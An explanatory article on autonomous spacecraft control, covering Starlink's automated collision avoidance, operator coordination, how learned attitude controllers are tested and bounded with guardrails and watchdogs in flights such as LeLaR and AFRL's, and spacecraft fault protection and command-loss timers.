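At ESA, a collision probability above 1 in 10,000 usually prompts several teams to work on a manoeuvre plan, according to Mediasat's *Starlink satellites dodged collisions over 207,000 times in six months* (2026). Because crossing the threshold does not itself change the orbit, the teams can ask how old the measurements are, whether the other object can move, and what the manoeuvre would interrupt.

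According to NASA, operators settle conjunctions (predicted close approaches) by phone and email, and a manoeuvre may take several days to plan and carry out. Operators therefore have to decide early, while the uncertainty in the predicted positions (σ) is still large. Nathan Benz, a NASA project manager, says his team occasionally makes a manoeuvre that it would have found unnecessary if it could have waited.

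Starlink satellites can wait longer because they plan their own maneuvers. Hejduk and colleagues, some of whom work at SpaceX, described the system in 2023. SpaceX asks the Space Force to screen a large volume around each satellite's path, so the warnings also cover objects the satellite might meet if it moved. SpaceX then sends these warnings to the satellite. About every ten minutes, the onboard software recalculates the satellite's position and predicts its path for the next 48 hours, including any burns it needs to stay in its assigned place. The software checks this path against the warnings and changes it until the collision risk is low enough.

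In the last 12 hours before a burn, only the collision-avoidance part of the software may change the plan. A manoeuvre usually takes place within about five hours of the final plan. Sometimes the manoeuvre creates a new conjunction further ahead than the software has checked, and the satellite has to manoeuvre again.

From December 2025 to May 2026, Starlink satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres, or about 1,140 a day. If an analyst needed half an hour to review each one (an invented figure), SpaceX would need about 71 analysts working eight-hour shifts every day, plus more to review the warnings that are dismissed.

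Much of this workload comes from SpaceX's own threshold, which is more than 300 times as strict as the usual 1 in 10,000. The filing doesn't include how many of the manoeuvres would have been necessary at the usual threshold. A company that relied on human review would probably choose a less strict threshold to keep the number of manoeuvres manageable, so automation also lets operators be more cautious.

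The threshold also makes it hard to tell how fast orbits are filling up. De Selding points out in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* that SpaceX lowered it during the half-year to May 2025, so earlier maneuver counts are not comparable. Later counts, which are a better guide, rose by 39 per cent from one half-year to the next, partly because the constellation grew.

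Small risks add up over many manoeuvres. Hugh Lewis, an astronautics professor at the University of Birmingham, estimates that each manoeuvre leaves a collision risk of about 1 in a million (Infobae's *Así esquiva Starlink la basura espacial* (2026)). SpaceX's forecasts suggest there could be a million manoeuvres a year from 2030, which would make the expected number of collisions one per year. If the software brought every risk down to SpaceX's threshold, the expected number would be at most 0.3 per year. Either figure could be wrong if the tracking data are poor, but better avoidance alone cannot reduce the expected number to zero.

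### When nobody is sure who should move

An active satellite is harder to avoid than a piece of debris because it may move too. In 2019 communication between two operators broke down even though people were in charge on both sides. ESA's wind-measuring satellite Aeolus was due to pass close to Starlink 44 on 2 September. According to SpaceX's statement at the time, the two teams exchanged emails on 28 August, when the probability of a collision was about 0.2 in 10,000, and agreed that no manoeuvre was necessary. New US Air Force data then raised the probability to about 17 in 10,000. ESA tried to reach SpaceX again, but a bug in SpaceX's paging system kept its on-call operator from seeing the messages. ESA moved Aeolus about half an orbit before the pass.

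The first decision was reasonable given the available data, and ESA's later decision was correct. But if ESA had assumed SpaceX would act on the new data, neither satellite would have moved. SpaceX now staffs a phone line around the clock, and urgent emails page its collision-avoidance operators.

Phone calls between operators are of little use when both satellites decide for themselves within hours. If two satellites on course to collide each raise their path by 500 m at that point, they will still collide, 500 m higher. Even if one operator has agreed to make all the avoidance maneuvers, the other satellite may make a routine burn to hold its position that brings back the risk of collision. Hejduk and colleagues conclude that current arrangements cannot resolve this when two fleets both plan at short notice, because neither operator can learn the other's plans in time. They compare the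 problem to the 2009 collision of an Iridium satellite with the Russian satellite Cosmos 2251, but the comparison is loose because Cosmos 2251 had been dead for years and could not have maneuvered.

One solution is to make one side predictable. Under an agreement with NASA, SpaceX moves its satellites out of the way, while NASA announces its satellites' manoeuvres at least 24 hours ahead and keeps to the announced path. This has worked, but it makes one party do all the avoiding and keeps the other from reacting quickly, so two fleets that both depend on quick reactions could not use it.

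When another operator's satellite is passing through Starlink's orbits on its way up or down, SpaceX usually divides responsibility by time. The other operator should deal with a predicted close approach well in advance, and Starlink takes over shortly before it happens. If the other operator has done nothing, or too little, the Starlink satellite can still move. Both operators have to know when responsibility passes to Starlink, or each could leave the maneuver to the other, which the arrangement is meant to prevent.

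### The Starling test

The four small satellites of NASA's Starling mission were built to plan their own manoeuvres and flew close to one of Starlink's orbital shells. NASA and SpaceX used this proximity to test coordination between two automatic systems.

A prototype screening service on the ground is designed to take planned trajectories from two satellite constellations, compare them quickly and warn of close approaches. One operator can then accept responsibility for moving, so the other knows not to dodge as well. Newman, who described the prototype at a 2024 conference, warned that the constellations would risk a collision if nobody screened their planned manoeuvres beforehand.

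The planners lowered the threshold so that harmless passes would trigger the process. People were to monitor the experiment with kill switches at hand and handle any serious close approach manually. In the test, Starling accepted responsibility through the service, then autonomously planned and carried out a manoeuvre that resolved a close approach with a Starlink satellite.

This shows that the exchange can work between two partners who designed it together. NASA's account describes only one resolved approach and gives no failure rate. It also doesn't cover what happens if both satellites accept responsibility at once, or if one accepts and then loses its link or its thruster fails. If a third operator didn't use the service, the service would have to rely on ordinary tracking to locate that operator's satellites.

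### Manoeuvres without warning

Many operators do not share their plans. SpaceX says that Starlink encountered about 650 other manoeuvring satellites in 2026 and that only about half of their operators shared flight paths (WFTV, *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions*, 2026). Over six months, the company counted about 164,000 close approaches within four hours of an unannounced manoeuvre. Most public information on these cases comes from SpaceX, which has an interest in blaming others, and not all of the approaches were dangerous.

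Tesla Mag's *SpaceX : deux satellites à 134 mètres, les opérateurs mis en cause* describes two cases from a note that SpaceX published on 6 October 2026. In one, a Starlink satellite was due to pass another satellite at about 9 km on 1 October 2025. Four and a half hours before the pass, the other satellite manoeuvred, and the predicted distance fell to 57 m. SpaceX detected the change within an hour, and the Starlink satellite moved to increase the distance to 1 km.

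In August 2026, an updated warning reached a Starlink satellite only 30 minutes before closest approach, too late to use its thrusters. The satellite turned its body and solar panels edge-on to the other craft, and they passed 134 m apart. Turning edge-on reduces the combined radius used to calculate the probability of collision. That probability is proportional to the square of the radius, so halving the radius cuts the risk to a quarter.

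Those hours matter because a satellite that starts earlier can avoid a collision with a much smaller change in speed. According to the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations, a satellite at 550 km needs a change of about 3 cm/s to shift its position along its orbit by 1 km in three and a half hours, but about 50 cm/s to do so in half an hour. With a weak thruster that accelerates the satellite by 0.2 mm/s² (an invented figure), the 3 cm/s burn takes two and a half minutes. The 50 cm/s burn takes more than 40 minutes, so the satellites would meet while the thruster was still firing.

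SpaceX argues in *Stargaze*, its description of its tracking system, that the 2025 escape might have failed if it had required human approval. At least three and a half hours remained after SpaceX detected the manoeuvre. An alert operator could have approved one burn in that time, but a team with hundreds of other warnings that day might not have. In the August case, a faster decision would not have helped much, because the warning came too late. The satellite would have had time to move only with earlier detection or an announcement from the other operator.

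SpaceX's filing supports this point. It lists 22 cases in six months in which a satellite did not reduce the risk as intended:

| Reported cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent radar tracking of the other object | 12 |
| Newly launched satellites not yet properly screened | 5 |
| Outage of the website that delivers the warnings | 3 |
| Another operator's trajectory missing or inaccurate | 2 |

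SpaceX attributes every failure to late or unreliable information about the other object. Three of the failures involved satellites from a single Chinese launch in December 2025, one of which passed within 200 m of a Starlink, according to Tom's Hardware's *Starlink VP confirms ‘dangerously close’ Chinese launch incident*. Regular screening can take from a day to several weeks to begin after a launch.

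Operators also disagree about what counts as an announcement. SpaceX reported an unannounced manoeuvre by an Astroscale spacecraft, but Astroscale said it had communicated the manoeuvre beforehand and followed Japanese guidelines (TechRider's *Starlink a evitat peste 300.000 de coliziuni ale sateliților în 2025*). Whoever is at fault, an announcement cannot help prevent a collision if it never reaches the other satellite's software.

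### What people still decide

People choose the threshold, and in doing so decide how much worse a collision is than an unnecessary dodge. Under the earlier rule for acting on an alarm, a threshold of 1 in 10,000 implies that a collision is about 10,000 times as bad, and SpaceX's threshold implies that it is about 3.3 million times as bad. A low threshold makes sense for a fleet that can dodge easily, since debris from a collision would endanger everyone nearby. But every dodge changes the forecast for neighbouring satellites and may force some of them to move. Operators therefore have reason to agree on thresholds, though they are not currently required to.

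Satellite operators also need to agree on who has the right of way. *Exploring the Effectiveness of Maneuvering Guidelines for Space Traffic Management* simulated several possible rules on a catalogue of real objects. The choice of rule meaningfully affected both efficiency and who had to manoeuvre. Having the less massive satellite move, for example, spread the manoeuvres more evenly. A simulation can't show whether an even spread is fair, though. A small university satellite may have much less fuel to spare than a commercial one, and a late arrival may have less claim to an orbit than a satellite already there.

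Governments have to decide whether to require satellite operators to share data. No global treaty requires it, Michael Nicolls, who runs Starlink's engineering, told a congress in October 2026 (UA.News' *SpaceX закликала ділитися даними після небезпечних зближень Starlink*). Some operators regard their manoeuvres as commercial secrets, and others lack their government's permission to publish them. SpaceX offers a free screening service that uses its satellites' star trackers, cameras that normally determine a satellite's orientation. But the service does not track every object in the public catalogues and can detect a manoeuvre only after it has begun, according to Starlink's documentation. Relying on the service would also make rivals dependent on SpaceX for safety. The US government is building a public alternative, the Traffic Coordination System for Space, which had 70 major users in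 August 2026. Shared data would also help a state that wants to prove another's fault after a collision in orbit.

Finally, people have to specify which manoeuvres a satellite may not make on its own. Mediasat describes a proposal to separate assessing the situation, deciding what to do, and authorising the manoeuvre. Operators could approve small, reversible corrections in advance, while large changes of orbit or moves near protected zones would need stricter conditions and coordination. A mandate could therefore let a satellite shift its path by up to 2 km on its own, but require human approval if the manoeuvre would bring it near a crewed station or use the fuel it needs to leave orbit at the end of its life. The mandate would also need to include instructions for what the satellite should do if approval does not arrive in time.

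## Testing and bounding a learned controller

A mandate that lets a satellite shift its path by 2 km is useful only if the controller stays within it. Engineers can check a hand-written rule line by line. A learned controller is usually a neural network with thousands of weights, and engineers can tell almost nothing from them about how it will behave in an untested situation. They therefore need evidence from tests and a separate function that intervenes when the tests have missed something.

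### The trust gap

Hobbs and colleagues call the main obstacle a "trust gap". Operators won't trust a learned controller with a spacecraft until it has a long test record, but it can't build that record until someone lets it control one.

The record would have to be very long. Take NASA's limit for losing a crew on a trip to the space station, 1 in 270, as the highest acceptable failure rate. If a controller fails with probability p in each trial, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 270 with 95 per cent confidence, testers need enough trials that a controller with that rate would pass them all at most 5 per cent of the time:

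(1 − 1/270)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1/270) ≈ 807.3.

That means 808 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the required number rises to about 1,280. Even a controller that fails only once in 1,000 trials on average has a 45 per cent chance of completing 808 without a failure.

A computer can simulate 808 trials quickly, but they all use the same model of the spacecraft. If that model doesn't include sticking wheels, the trials provide no evidence about how the controller handles them. Trials on real hardware are more informative but much slower. If each took an hour (an illustrative figure), 808 trials would occupy the test bench continuously for about 34 days, and engineers would have to start again whenever they retrained the network.

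Training adds another source of error. It starts from random numbers set by a value called a seed, and a network that does well with one seed may do badly with another. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, Jain and Linares (2026) had a language model propose changes to the training of two simulated rendezvous and docking controllers. They accepted an improvement only if it was much larger than the usual variation between seeds and reappeared with new seeds. They also removed the changes one at a time to see which mattered. Their docking controller stayed out of the keep-out zone on every seed. These checks make a lucky training run less likely to be mistaken for a good method, but they don't test the simulation itself.

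A mathematical proof would make this counting unnecessary, but Hobbs and colleagues say current proof methods for neural networks can handle only a few variables over short periods, which makes them impractical for complex spacecraft control.

### The test ladder

Engineers therefore test in stages, replacing simulated parts with real ones as they go. Hobbs and colleagues describe six.

| Stage | What is real | What it can catch |
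|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | Nothing; the model uses textbook equations | A poor strategy or a badly chosen reward |
| Detailed simulation | Nothing, but engineers check the model against spacecraft data | Motors at their limits, unexpected effects of one subsystem on another |
| Flight processor | The computer | Late answers, wrong message formats, commands that come too often |
| Real hardware | The computer, control board, sensors or wheels | Faulty connections, parts that respond differently from their models |
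| Physical emulation | Movement, light or contact in a laboratory | Sensitivity to noise, camera errors, a gripper that pushes its target away |
| Orbit | Everything | Whatever the earlier stages left out |

In the first stage, testers can run thousands of random cases. They can also use adaptive stress testing, in which a search program looks for conditions that make the controller fail. This method finds rare failures much faster than random sampling, but testers can't use it to estimate how often those failures would happen in flight, because the search favors conditions likely to cause them.

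Traditional spacecraft testing often plays recorded data into the software to check that it runs properly. Hobbs and colleagues want every stage of testing to be closed-loop instead, so that each command changes what the controller measures next. If a controller always turns the spacecraft a little too far, a test with recorded data can miss the problem, because the next measurement is the same whatever the controller does and each command may look reasonable. In a closed loop, the spacecraft overshoots, turns back, overshoots again and may start to swing.

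Physical emulation uses robot arms, drones or platforms that float on a film of air. A laboratory may let 1 m stand for 1,000 m in space, so a 1 cm error in a robot arm's position becomes a 10 m error in the simulated spacecraft's position. This makes the setup poor for measuring accuracy but good for testing whether a controller can tolerate much more noise than it should meet in orbit.

### Switching and filtering

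The tests will miss something, so engineers can add runtime assurance, a separate, simpler function that checks the controller's commands in flight and changes or replaces unsafe ones. Hobbs and colleagues also call such functions guardrails.

When a switching guardrail predicts a violation, it takes control from the network. It may hand control to a simpler controller that can finish the job, or start a fixed response such as safe mode. A filtering guardrail leaves the network in control and changes its command as little as possible. A filter can combine several limits in one calculation, whereas a switch usually handles only one or a few and tends to intervene earlier than necessary.

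Both need a way to recognise danger. Sometimes an inequality is enough, such as a minimum angle between a camera and the Sun. When nobody can write one, the function can predict the spacecraft's path and check whether it stays within the limits.

A guardrail's options also depend on which control layer it can access. If a network outputs wheel torques, a filter can trim them. If the network only chooses which way the satellite should face, a guardrail at that level has to switch controllers or change the goal it gives the network, and it can't directly enforce a torque limit.

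### A speed limit that follows from braking

Take a chaser with 15 m left before the boundary of a keep-out zone and thrusters that can slow it by at most 0.01 m/s². Let d be the distance left, v the closing speed and a the greatest deceleration. The chaser can stop in time only if v²/2a is no more than d, which means

v ≤ √(2ad) = √(2 × 0.01 × 15) ≈ 0.55 m/s.

A switching guardrail could pass on the network's commands until the chaser nearly reaches this speed, then brake fully until the chaser stops. Designers would have to set the switching speed a little lower because software checks at intervals, and a chaser moving at 0.55 m/s travels more than half a metre between checks one second apart.

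A filter can begin more gently by using a control barrier function, a number that is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge. Here it can be

h = 2ad − v².

The filter allows h to shrink only in proportion to its size:

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where the designers choose γ. As h approaches zero it has to shrink more and more slowly, so it never drops below zero. If u is the chaser's acceleration towards the boundary, the condition works out to

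u ≤ γh/2v − a.

With γ = 0.1 per second (an invented figure) and 15 m left, the filter has these effects:

| Closing speed | h | Greatest u allowed | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m/s | 0.21 | 0.025 m/s² | Passes every command, since the thrusters can manage only 0.01 |
| 0.40 m/s | 0.14 | 0.0075 m/s² | Weakens a full-power acceleration |
| 0.50 m/s | 0.05 | −0.005 m/s² | Brakes with at least half power |
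| 0.548 m/s | 0 | −0.01 m/s² | Brakes with full power |

Because h already includes the braking limit, the filter never requires more than full braking as long as h is not negative. A barrier function based only on distance might let the chaser approach too fast for any permitted command to stop it.

When there are several limits, a filter searches for the command closest to the network's that satisfies them all. There may be no such command, for example if braking would use protected fuel. People therefore have to rank the limits beforehand, as with conflicting rules in a mandate.

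### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the numbers in the formula. If the sensors overestimate the distance by 3 m, the true limit is √(2 × 0.01 × 12), or 0.49 m/s. If they also understate the speed by 5 cm/s, the filter must keep the measured speed at or below 0.44 m/s. Even if its mathematics is sound, a filter given the wrong position could fail as DART's collision-avoidance function did.

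Weak thrusters are just as dangerous. If a fault halves the deceleration to 0.005 m/s², a chaser moving at 0.55 m/s needs 30 m to stop and ends up 15 m inside the zone. Designers can base the speed limit on the weakest thrust they expect, which gives 0.39 m/s in this case, or have the filter lower the limit when it detects a fault.

The straight-line model also leaves out orbital motion, which the full filter has to account for. Under the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations, a chaser moving along the orbit at 0.55 m/s accelerates sideways at about 0.0012 m/s², an eighth of its maximum braking deceleration. The filter also enforces only the limits its designers specified, so it could keep a chaser out of the zone while the battery runs flat.

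A filter also doesn't ensure that the spacecraft completes its task. A docking craft eventually has to go where a simple filter would stop it. *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (Thorup, Castelletto et al., 2026) works with the set of states from which a craft can reach the docking port without a collision. Software can calculate such a set on a grid for up to five or six dimensions. Docking has 13, with three each for position, velocity and rotation rate, and usually four for orientation. With 100 grid points per dimension, the grid grows from 10¹² points for six dimensions to 10²⁶ for 13.

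Thorup and colleagues therefore trained a neural network for 28 hours to approximate the set. In simulated dockings, controllers based on the network succeeded more often than the competing methods. On a simpler problem with six dimensions, the network closely matched the grid solution. The full problem had no grid solution to check the network against, so the network is another learned component that needs testing.

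### Watching the network from inside

A guardrail compares the spacecraft's state with a limit, while a watchdog monitors for signs that the controller is about to perform badly or is operating outside the conditions in which it was tested.

Hobbs and colleagues use a monitor called BetterNet. During simulations, engineers record the outputs of units inside the control network and how well each run meets the requirements, then fit a statistical model that links the two. In flight, BetterNet reads the same units and estimates how likely the network is to meet its requirements. It also gives an outlier score, which rises when the units' activity is unlike anything in the simulations.

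The two numbers are most useful together. If predicted performance and the outlier score are both low, the problem is one the engineers have seen before. If the outlier score is high, they should not rely on the performance estimate, even if it looks good. The image checks for pose networks have a similar purpose, but they detect unfamiliar images, whereas this watchdog monitors control.

A watchdog needs another controller to hand over to, and its designers have to choose a warning threshold. If the watchdog warns too readily, the learned controller will hardly ever fly. The earlier rule for acting on an alarm can help designers choose the threshold.

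### LeLaR on InnoCube

InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite from the University of Würzburg and the Technical University of Berlin, went into orbit in January 2025. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes how a neural network trained only in simulation later turned the satellite.

Once a second, the network receives 39 numbers, including the attitude error, the rotation rate and the wheel speeds. Most of these quantities are given for both the current moment and the one before. The network outputs a torque for each of three reaction wheels. It has three hidden layers of 64 units and runs in 38 milliseconds on a 40 MHz processor. The last round of training took a billion steps, or about 32 years of simulated flight at one step per second.

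The reward was highest when the satellite was within about 1 degree of its target and hardly turning. Turning further away from the target, rotating faster than 10 degrees per second and changing the torque abruptly all reduced it. To prepare the network for an imperfect model, the team varied the satellite's moment of inertia by up to 15 per cent on each axis. They also added sensor noise, which they based on measurements in a vacuum chamber and increased by a fifth.

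A conventional safety cage ran alongside the network and capped the torque and speed of the wheels. If the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees per second on any axis, the cage would shut the controller down and leave the satellite drifting until operators reset it. InnoCube can drift safely because its solar panels collect enough power even while it tumbles. A lander near the ground has no equally safe way to switch off its controller.

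The first manoeuvre took place on 30 October 2025. After 114 seconds, the satellite was within 1 degree of its target on all three axes and stayed there for the rest of the recording, more than four minutes. In December the team compared a retrained version with the satellite's standard controller, which uses the formula

torque = −k_p × attitude error − k_d × rotation rate.

The first term turns the satellite towards its target and the second slows the turn. Engineers choose the constants k_p and k_d. A turn counted as settled if the error stayed below 1 degree on every axis for at least 15 seconds.

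| Result | Learned controller | Standard controller |
|---|---|---|
| Seven turns, the last six identical: settled | 7 | 3 |
| Time to settle | 44–96 s | 66–74 s |
| Six different turns: settled | 6 | 2 |
| Time to settle | 52–124 s | 78–134 s |
| Error limit at which all turns settled | 1 degree | 1.8 and 2.0 degrees |

This doesn't show that learned controllers are generally better. Engineers had tuned the standard controller by hand for a mission whose strictest accuracy requirement was only 17 degrees, and they did not retune it after launch. The standard controller also moved the wheels more smoothly. Djebko and colleagues present the standard controller's results as context and describe their own method as an addition to existing control theory.

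More impressively, the network worked despite wheel faults that its training had left out. The wheels sometimes took up to 20 seconds to respond after being switched on. At low speeds, one of them did not respond to commands for several seconds and then jumped. In the series of seven turns, the satellite took an average of 66 seconds to settle, compared with 34 in simulation, but it reached the required accuracy every time. The team kept these faults out of the simulation even after finding them, to see whether the network would work without retraining.

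Thirteen successes in 13 turns are consistent with a failure rate of up to 21 per cent. The satellite also estimated its attitude only by adding up its gyroscope readings. If those readings drifted, the satellite could have turned slowly away from its target while the recorded error stayed small. The experiment therefore tested how well the network steered by the estimated attitude, but did not measure how accurately the satellite pointed.

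No turn triggered the safety cage's shutdown. That is a good sign for the network, but it means the flight did not test the shutdown.

### The US Air Force flight

The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2026) announced on 28 July that a neural network it had trained with reinforcement learning had controlled a satellite's orientation in orbit. The satellite was a CubeSat made of six units, each about 10 cm across. The network chose a series of orientations and the satellite's attitude-control system carried them out, whereas LeLaR's network commanded the wheels itself.

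The network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction fixed relative to the orbit, and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. The Sun moves across the view as the satellite circles Earth, and if the Sun comes within 15 degrees of the target direction, no attitude satisfies both requirements.

Before the flight, the team ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests on the flight processor and eight with a twin of the satellite's attitude-control board. They skipped physical emulation mainly because the network used no cameras. The processor tests uncovered an error in the calculation of the commanded attitudes and showed that the software sent commands too often for the satellite to settle between them. The 18 tests on the processor and hardware were useful for finding mistakes but far too few to measure reliability. Even if all of them had gone perfectly, they would have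 been consistent with a failure rate of up to 15 per cent.

In orbit, the satellite followed its target while the Sun was far enough away, then turned aside as the Sun approached. It kept to the 45-degree limit throughout. At about 1,250 seconds it turned more than 30 degrees from its target and no longer met the pointing requirement. This failure was acceptable because sunlight can damage a sensor, while a missed observation usually does little harm.

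In the ground tests, simulated attitudes were mostly within 5 degrees of the real ones, with the largest differences just after big turns. This shows that the models describe the satellite well. But the team ran these comparisons after the flight, starting from the satellite's actual attitude and motion. Predicting the flight beforehand would have been harder, because nobody knew exactly what the starting attitude and motion would be.

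BetterNet's predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, some 350 seconds before the pointing failed. Its outlier score stayed low, so this kind of trouble resembled cases in the simulations. Almost six minutes is plenty of time to hand over to another controller or warn an operator. But one correct warning doesn't show how often the watchdog would miss a failure or raise a false alarm. The Sun's path is easy to calculate, so a simple program might have predicted this failure just as early. A better test would be a failure that nobody could calculate in advance, such as a wheel that gradually loses power.

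Infobae's *Cómo funciona la IA que controla satélites sin intervención de humanos* (2026) reports that the watchdog and the guardrails both ran in shadow mode, which means they recorded when they would have stepped in but could not take control. The flight is evidence that the network could do this task and that the watchdog's model worked on real flight data at least once. Hobbs and colleagues leave the guardrail results for a later publication, so we don't yet know whether the guardrails would have prevented a violation or interrupted the network unnecessarily.

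### Who was first

Several teams claim to have been first, and most of the claims turn out to cover different things.

| Test | Date | What the learned software controlled | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Naval Research Laboratory | May 2025 | A free-flying robot inside the space station | First control of such a robot by reinforcement learning in space |
| LeLaR | October 2025 | The reaction wheels of a satellite | First AI-based attitude controller to work in orbit |
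| AFRL | Announced July 2026 | The attitudes a satellite should take | First AI in direct control of an essential spacecraft function, according to Infobae |

The first row comes from GovCIO Media's *NRL demonstrates first reinforcement learning robot control in space*. The robot it describes flew in air inside a crewed station, so LeLaR has the best claim to being the first project to control a satellite's attitude with a learned controller. An earlier European project, HOPAS, had aimed to do this on ESA's OPS-SAT satellite, but its network controlled the full loop only in simulation and ground tests.

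Infobae's claim is wrong, because LeLaR controlled the same essential function nine months before the AFRL announcement. Hobbs and colleagues mention the Würzburg flight in their own paper. Remote Agent, which ran much of a spacecraft in 1999, is an even earlier example if AI includes software without machine learning. Air Force Materiel Command's *AI in Space* describes the achievement more carefully, as a shift from AI that manages sensors and payloads to AI that commands a spacecraft's orientation. AFRL added a learned controller one layer further up and a watchdog that monitored it.

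Another test followed in August 2026, announced on the 24th in SatNews' *Shield AI and Sedaro Validate On-Orbit AI Pilot and Edge Autonomy* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *In Orbit Aerospace pivots to onboard spacecraft autonomy* identifies the software as Hivemind, an "AI pilot" from the US defence company Shield AI, and the spacecraft as a NOVI satellite. The word "pilot" could cover anything from proposing a plan to firing thrusters. To compare the test with LeLaR, readers need to know what Hivemind commanded, which controller stood by as a backup, and how many runs failed.

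The Vanguard USA also reports that In Orbit Aerospace, a California start-up, plans to run its autonomy software in shadow mode on an AFRL and NASA mission in early 2027. The company originally designed the software for the radio blackout during re-entry.

### Combining learned and conventional control

Following ESA's advice to combine machine learning with existing methods can limit how much anyone has to trust a network. In HOPAS, for example, a conventional controller calculates the command and the network adds a correction.

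Suppose engineers have proved that the conventional controller keeps a satellite within 2 degrees of its target despite any unexpected torque of up to 0.3 millinewton metres (all figures are invented). If software caps the network's correction at 0.2 millinewton metres, the proof covers any correction the network could produce, because the correction counts as another unexpected torque. That leaves a margin of 0.1 for real disturbances. A larger cap would let the network improve performance more but would reduce that margin.

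In the AFRL flight, by contrast, a network chose the attitudes and a separate control system turned the satellite. LeLaR's network replaced the standard controller completely, and only the safety cage was conventional. Of the three arrangements, LeLaR's relied most on the network, although the consequences of a mistake were small.

Casasco argues that before ESA can use machine learning in mission-critical systems, engineers need agreed measures of performance and robustness, fault protection that works with learned components, and proof methods that still work for large networks. He expects the proof methods to come from the car industry or civil aviation first. In the meantime, he recommends experiments in orbit, more strongly than for other new technologies. These experiments are a sensible response to the trust gap if, like InnoCube's, they use a cheap satellite with a safe state to fall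 back on.

### Learning in orbit

All the networks in these satellite tests stayed fixed during a manoeuvre. Hobbs and colleagues expect this to change in stages. At first, engineers train and test a network on the ground and then fly it. Next, they keep training it on the ground with new flight data and send up tested updates. Eventually, spacecraft may train their own networks.

InnoCube has come close to the second stage. After launch, its operators tightened the safety limits, so the team retrained the network on the ground and uploaded the new version. The satellite can store several networks, and operators choose which one to load, so they can go back to the old one if an update performs badly.

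Training on board removes that pause for testing. The 808 trials would apply to one fixed network, and every change to its weights produces an untested controller. A change might improve control in the past week's conditions but worsen the network's response to a fault that last occurred in simulation. The spacecraft could repeat some tests on board, but only with the scenarios and model it carries.

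Training can also make a watchdog such as BetterNet unreliable, because the watchdog relies on a link between the activity inside one particular network and that network's performance. If the network's weights change, the same activity may mean something else, and the warnings may become unreliable when they are most needed. A guardrail that checks only speed, distance and thrust doesn't have this weakness, provided that nothing the spacecraft learns can alter it.

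ESA sees on-board training as a long-term way to adapt to unknown environments, and plans a more limited version for 2026 to 2028. The spacecraft would learn a model of something hard to describe in equations, such as sloshing fuel, and a conventional method would use that model to choose commands. Casasco stresses that the learned model must include an estimate of its own uncertainty. The controller can then keep wider margins where that uncertainty is high. Hobbs and colleagues expect safety during on-board training to depend heavily on watchdogs and guardrails, but leave verifying continuous learning in orbit to future work.

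## Keeping a way for people to take back control

A watchdog or guardrail can stop a failing controller, but somebody may still have to take over and repair the damage. People do this by radio for an uncrewed spacecraft, but astronauts on a crewed one may have to do it by hand, perhaps after hours of watching the automation work.

### Fault protection and the command-loss timer

Fault protection consists of monitors and responses. A monitor compares a reading, such as a voltage, with a limit, and usually waits for several bad readings in a row before it triggers a response. Suppose noise pushes one reading in 1,000 past the limit, and the software takes ten readings a second. A monitor that reacted to every bad reading would raise 864 false alarms a day. If it waited for three in a row, it would raise about one every three years, as long as the noise affects each reading independently. Waiting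 doesn't help if the limit is wrong, because normal readings can then all fall outside it.

Spacecraft software usually responds to a fault in escalating steps. It may restart the faulty unit, then switch to a backup, and finally put the craft into safe mode. In July 2015, ten days before the New Horizons probe reached Pluto, its main computer became overloaded. The probe switched to its backup computer, entered safe mode and was back in contact within an hour and a half. Although a signal took about four and a half hours each way, the team restored normal operations in three days. For the flyby itself, engineers had prepared a different response to faults. The probe would have fixed what it could and resumed its observations, because it would have missed Pluto if it had waited for help.

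Safe mode is useful only if people can reach the craft. Engineers therefore add a command-loss timer, which restarts whenever the craft receives a valid command. If the timer runs out, the craft responds as if its own equipment were at fault and tries other ways to receive signals from Earth. It may switch to a backup receiver, use an antenna with a wider beam, or turn towards Earth's expected position.

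If the timer runs for T days and the craft then spends s days on each of n alternatives, restoring contact may take T + ns days. With a seven-day timer and six alternatives of half a day each, that is ten days. T has to be longer than any planned silence, and the total has to be shorter than the time the craft can survive alone.

Voyager 2 shows both the risks and the benefits of such automation. In April 1978, its controllers forgot to send a command for a week, and the timer ran out although nothing was wrong. The probe switched to its backup receiver, which was faulty. Soon after it switched back, the main receiver failed permanently, and the probe has relied on the faulty backup ever since. In July 2023, controllers accidentally sent a command that turned its antenna 2 degrees away from Earth. The probe was due to realign its antenna automatically in October, which would probably have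 restored contact, but controllers reached it sooner with an especially strong signal.

A timer that runs for days cannot save a spacecraft that loses power within hours. NASA's Mars orbiter MAVEN was working normally when it passed behind Mars on 6 December 2025, but controllers heard nothing when it should have emerged half an hour later. *NASA ends MAVEN Mars orbiter mission after December communication failure* (Shah, 2026) reports that the orbiter was spinning at 2.7 revolutions per minute and that its batteries drained over several hours. Signals took about 20 minutes each way, so people had little chance to diagnose the spin and stop it. Investigators were still looking for the cause when NASA declared the mission over in June 2026, according to *NASA declares its Mars Maven spacecraft dead after six months of silence* (Dunn, 2026).

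### How Otter 24C lost its radio

Fault protection can also cause the loss of contact it is meant to fix. Starfish Space's Otter 24C launched on 1 October 2026 for NASA's Small Spacecraft Propulsion and Inspection Capability (SSPICY) mission. Starting in early 2027, it was to inspect up to four dead American satellites and rocket bodies from within a few hundred metres. NASA expected the spacecraft's guidance software to need little help from the ground.

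Starfish made contact after launch but lost it while still switching on and calibrating the craft's systems, according to MeteoWeb's *Addio al satellite Otter* (2026). On 3 November, after contact had already ended, the company announced that the craft was beyond recovery. Boyle (2026), in *Starfish Space loses contact with its Otter spacecraft, ending satellite inspection mission*, reports that the NASA mission was worth $15 million and that Starfish and NASA may pursue its aims on other flights.

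The faulty function was part of the satellite bus, which provides power, computing and communication. Starfish had bought the bus from Astro Digital. *Starfish Space loses contact with 1st 'Otter' servicing spacecraft* quotes Starfish as saying the fault protection "had an error that turned off the radio and prevented re-establishing communications". MeteoWeb adds that the software is still keeping the radio off.

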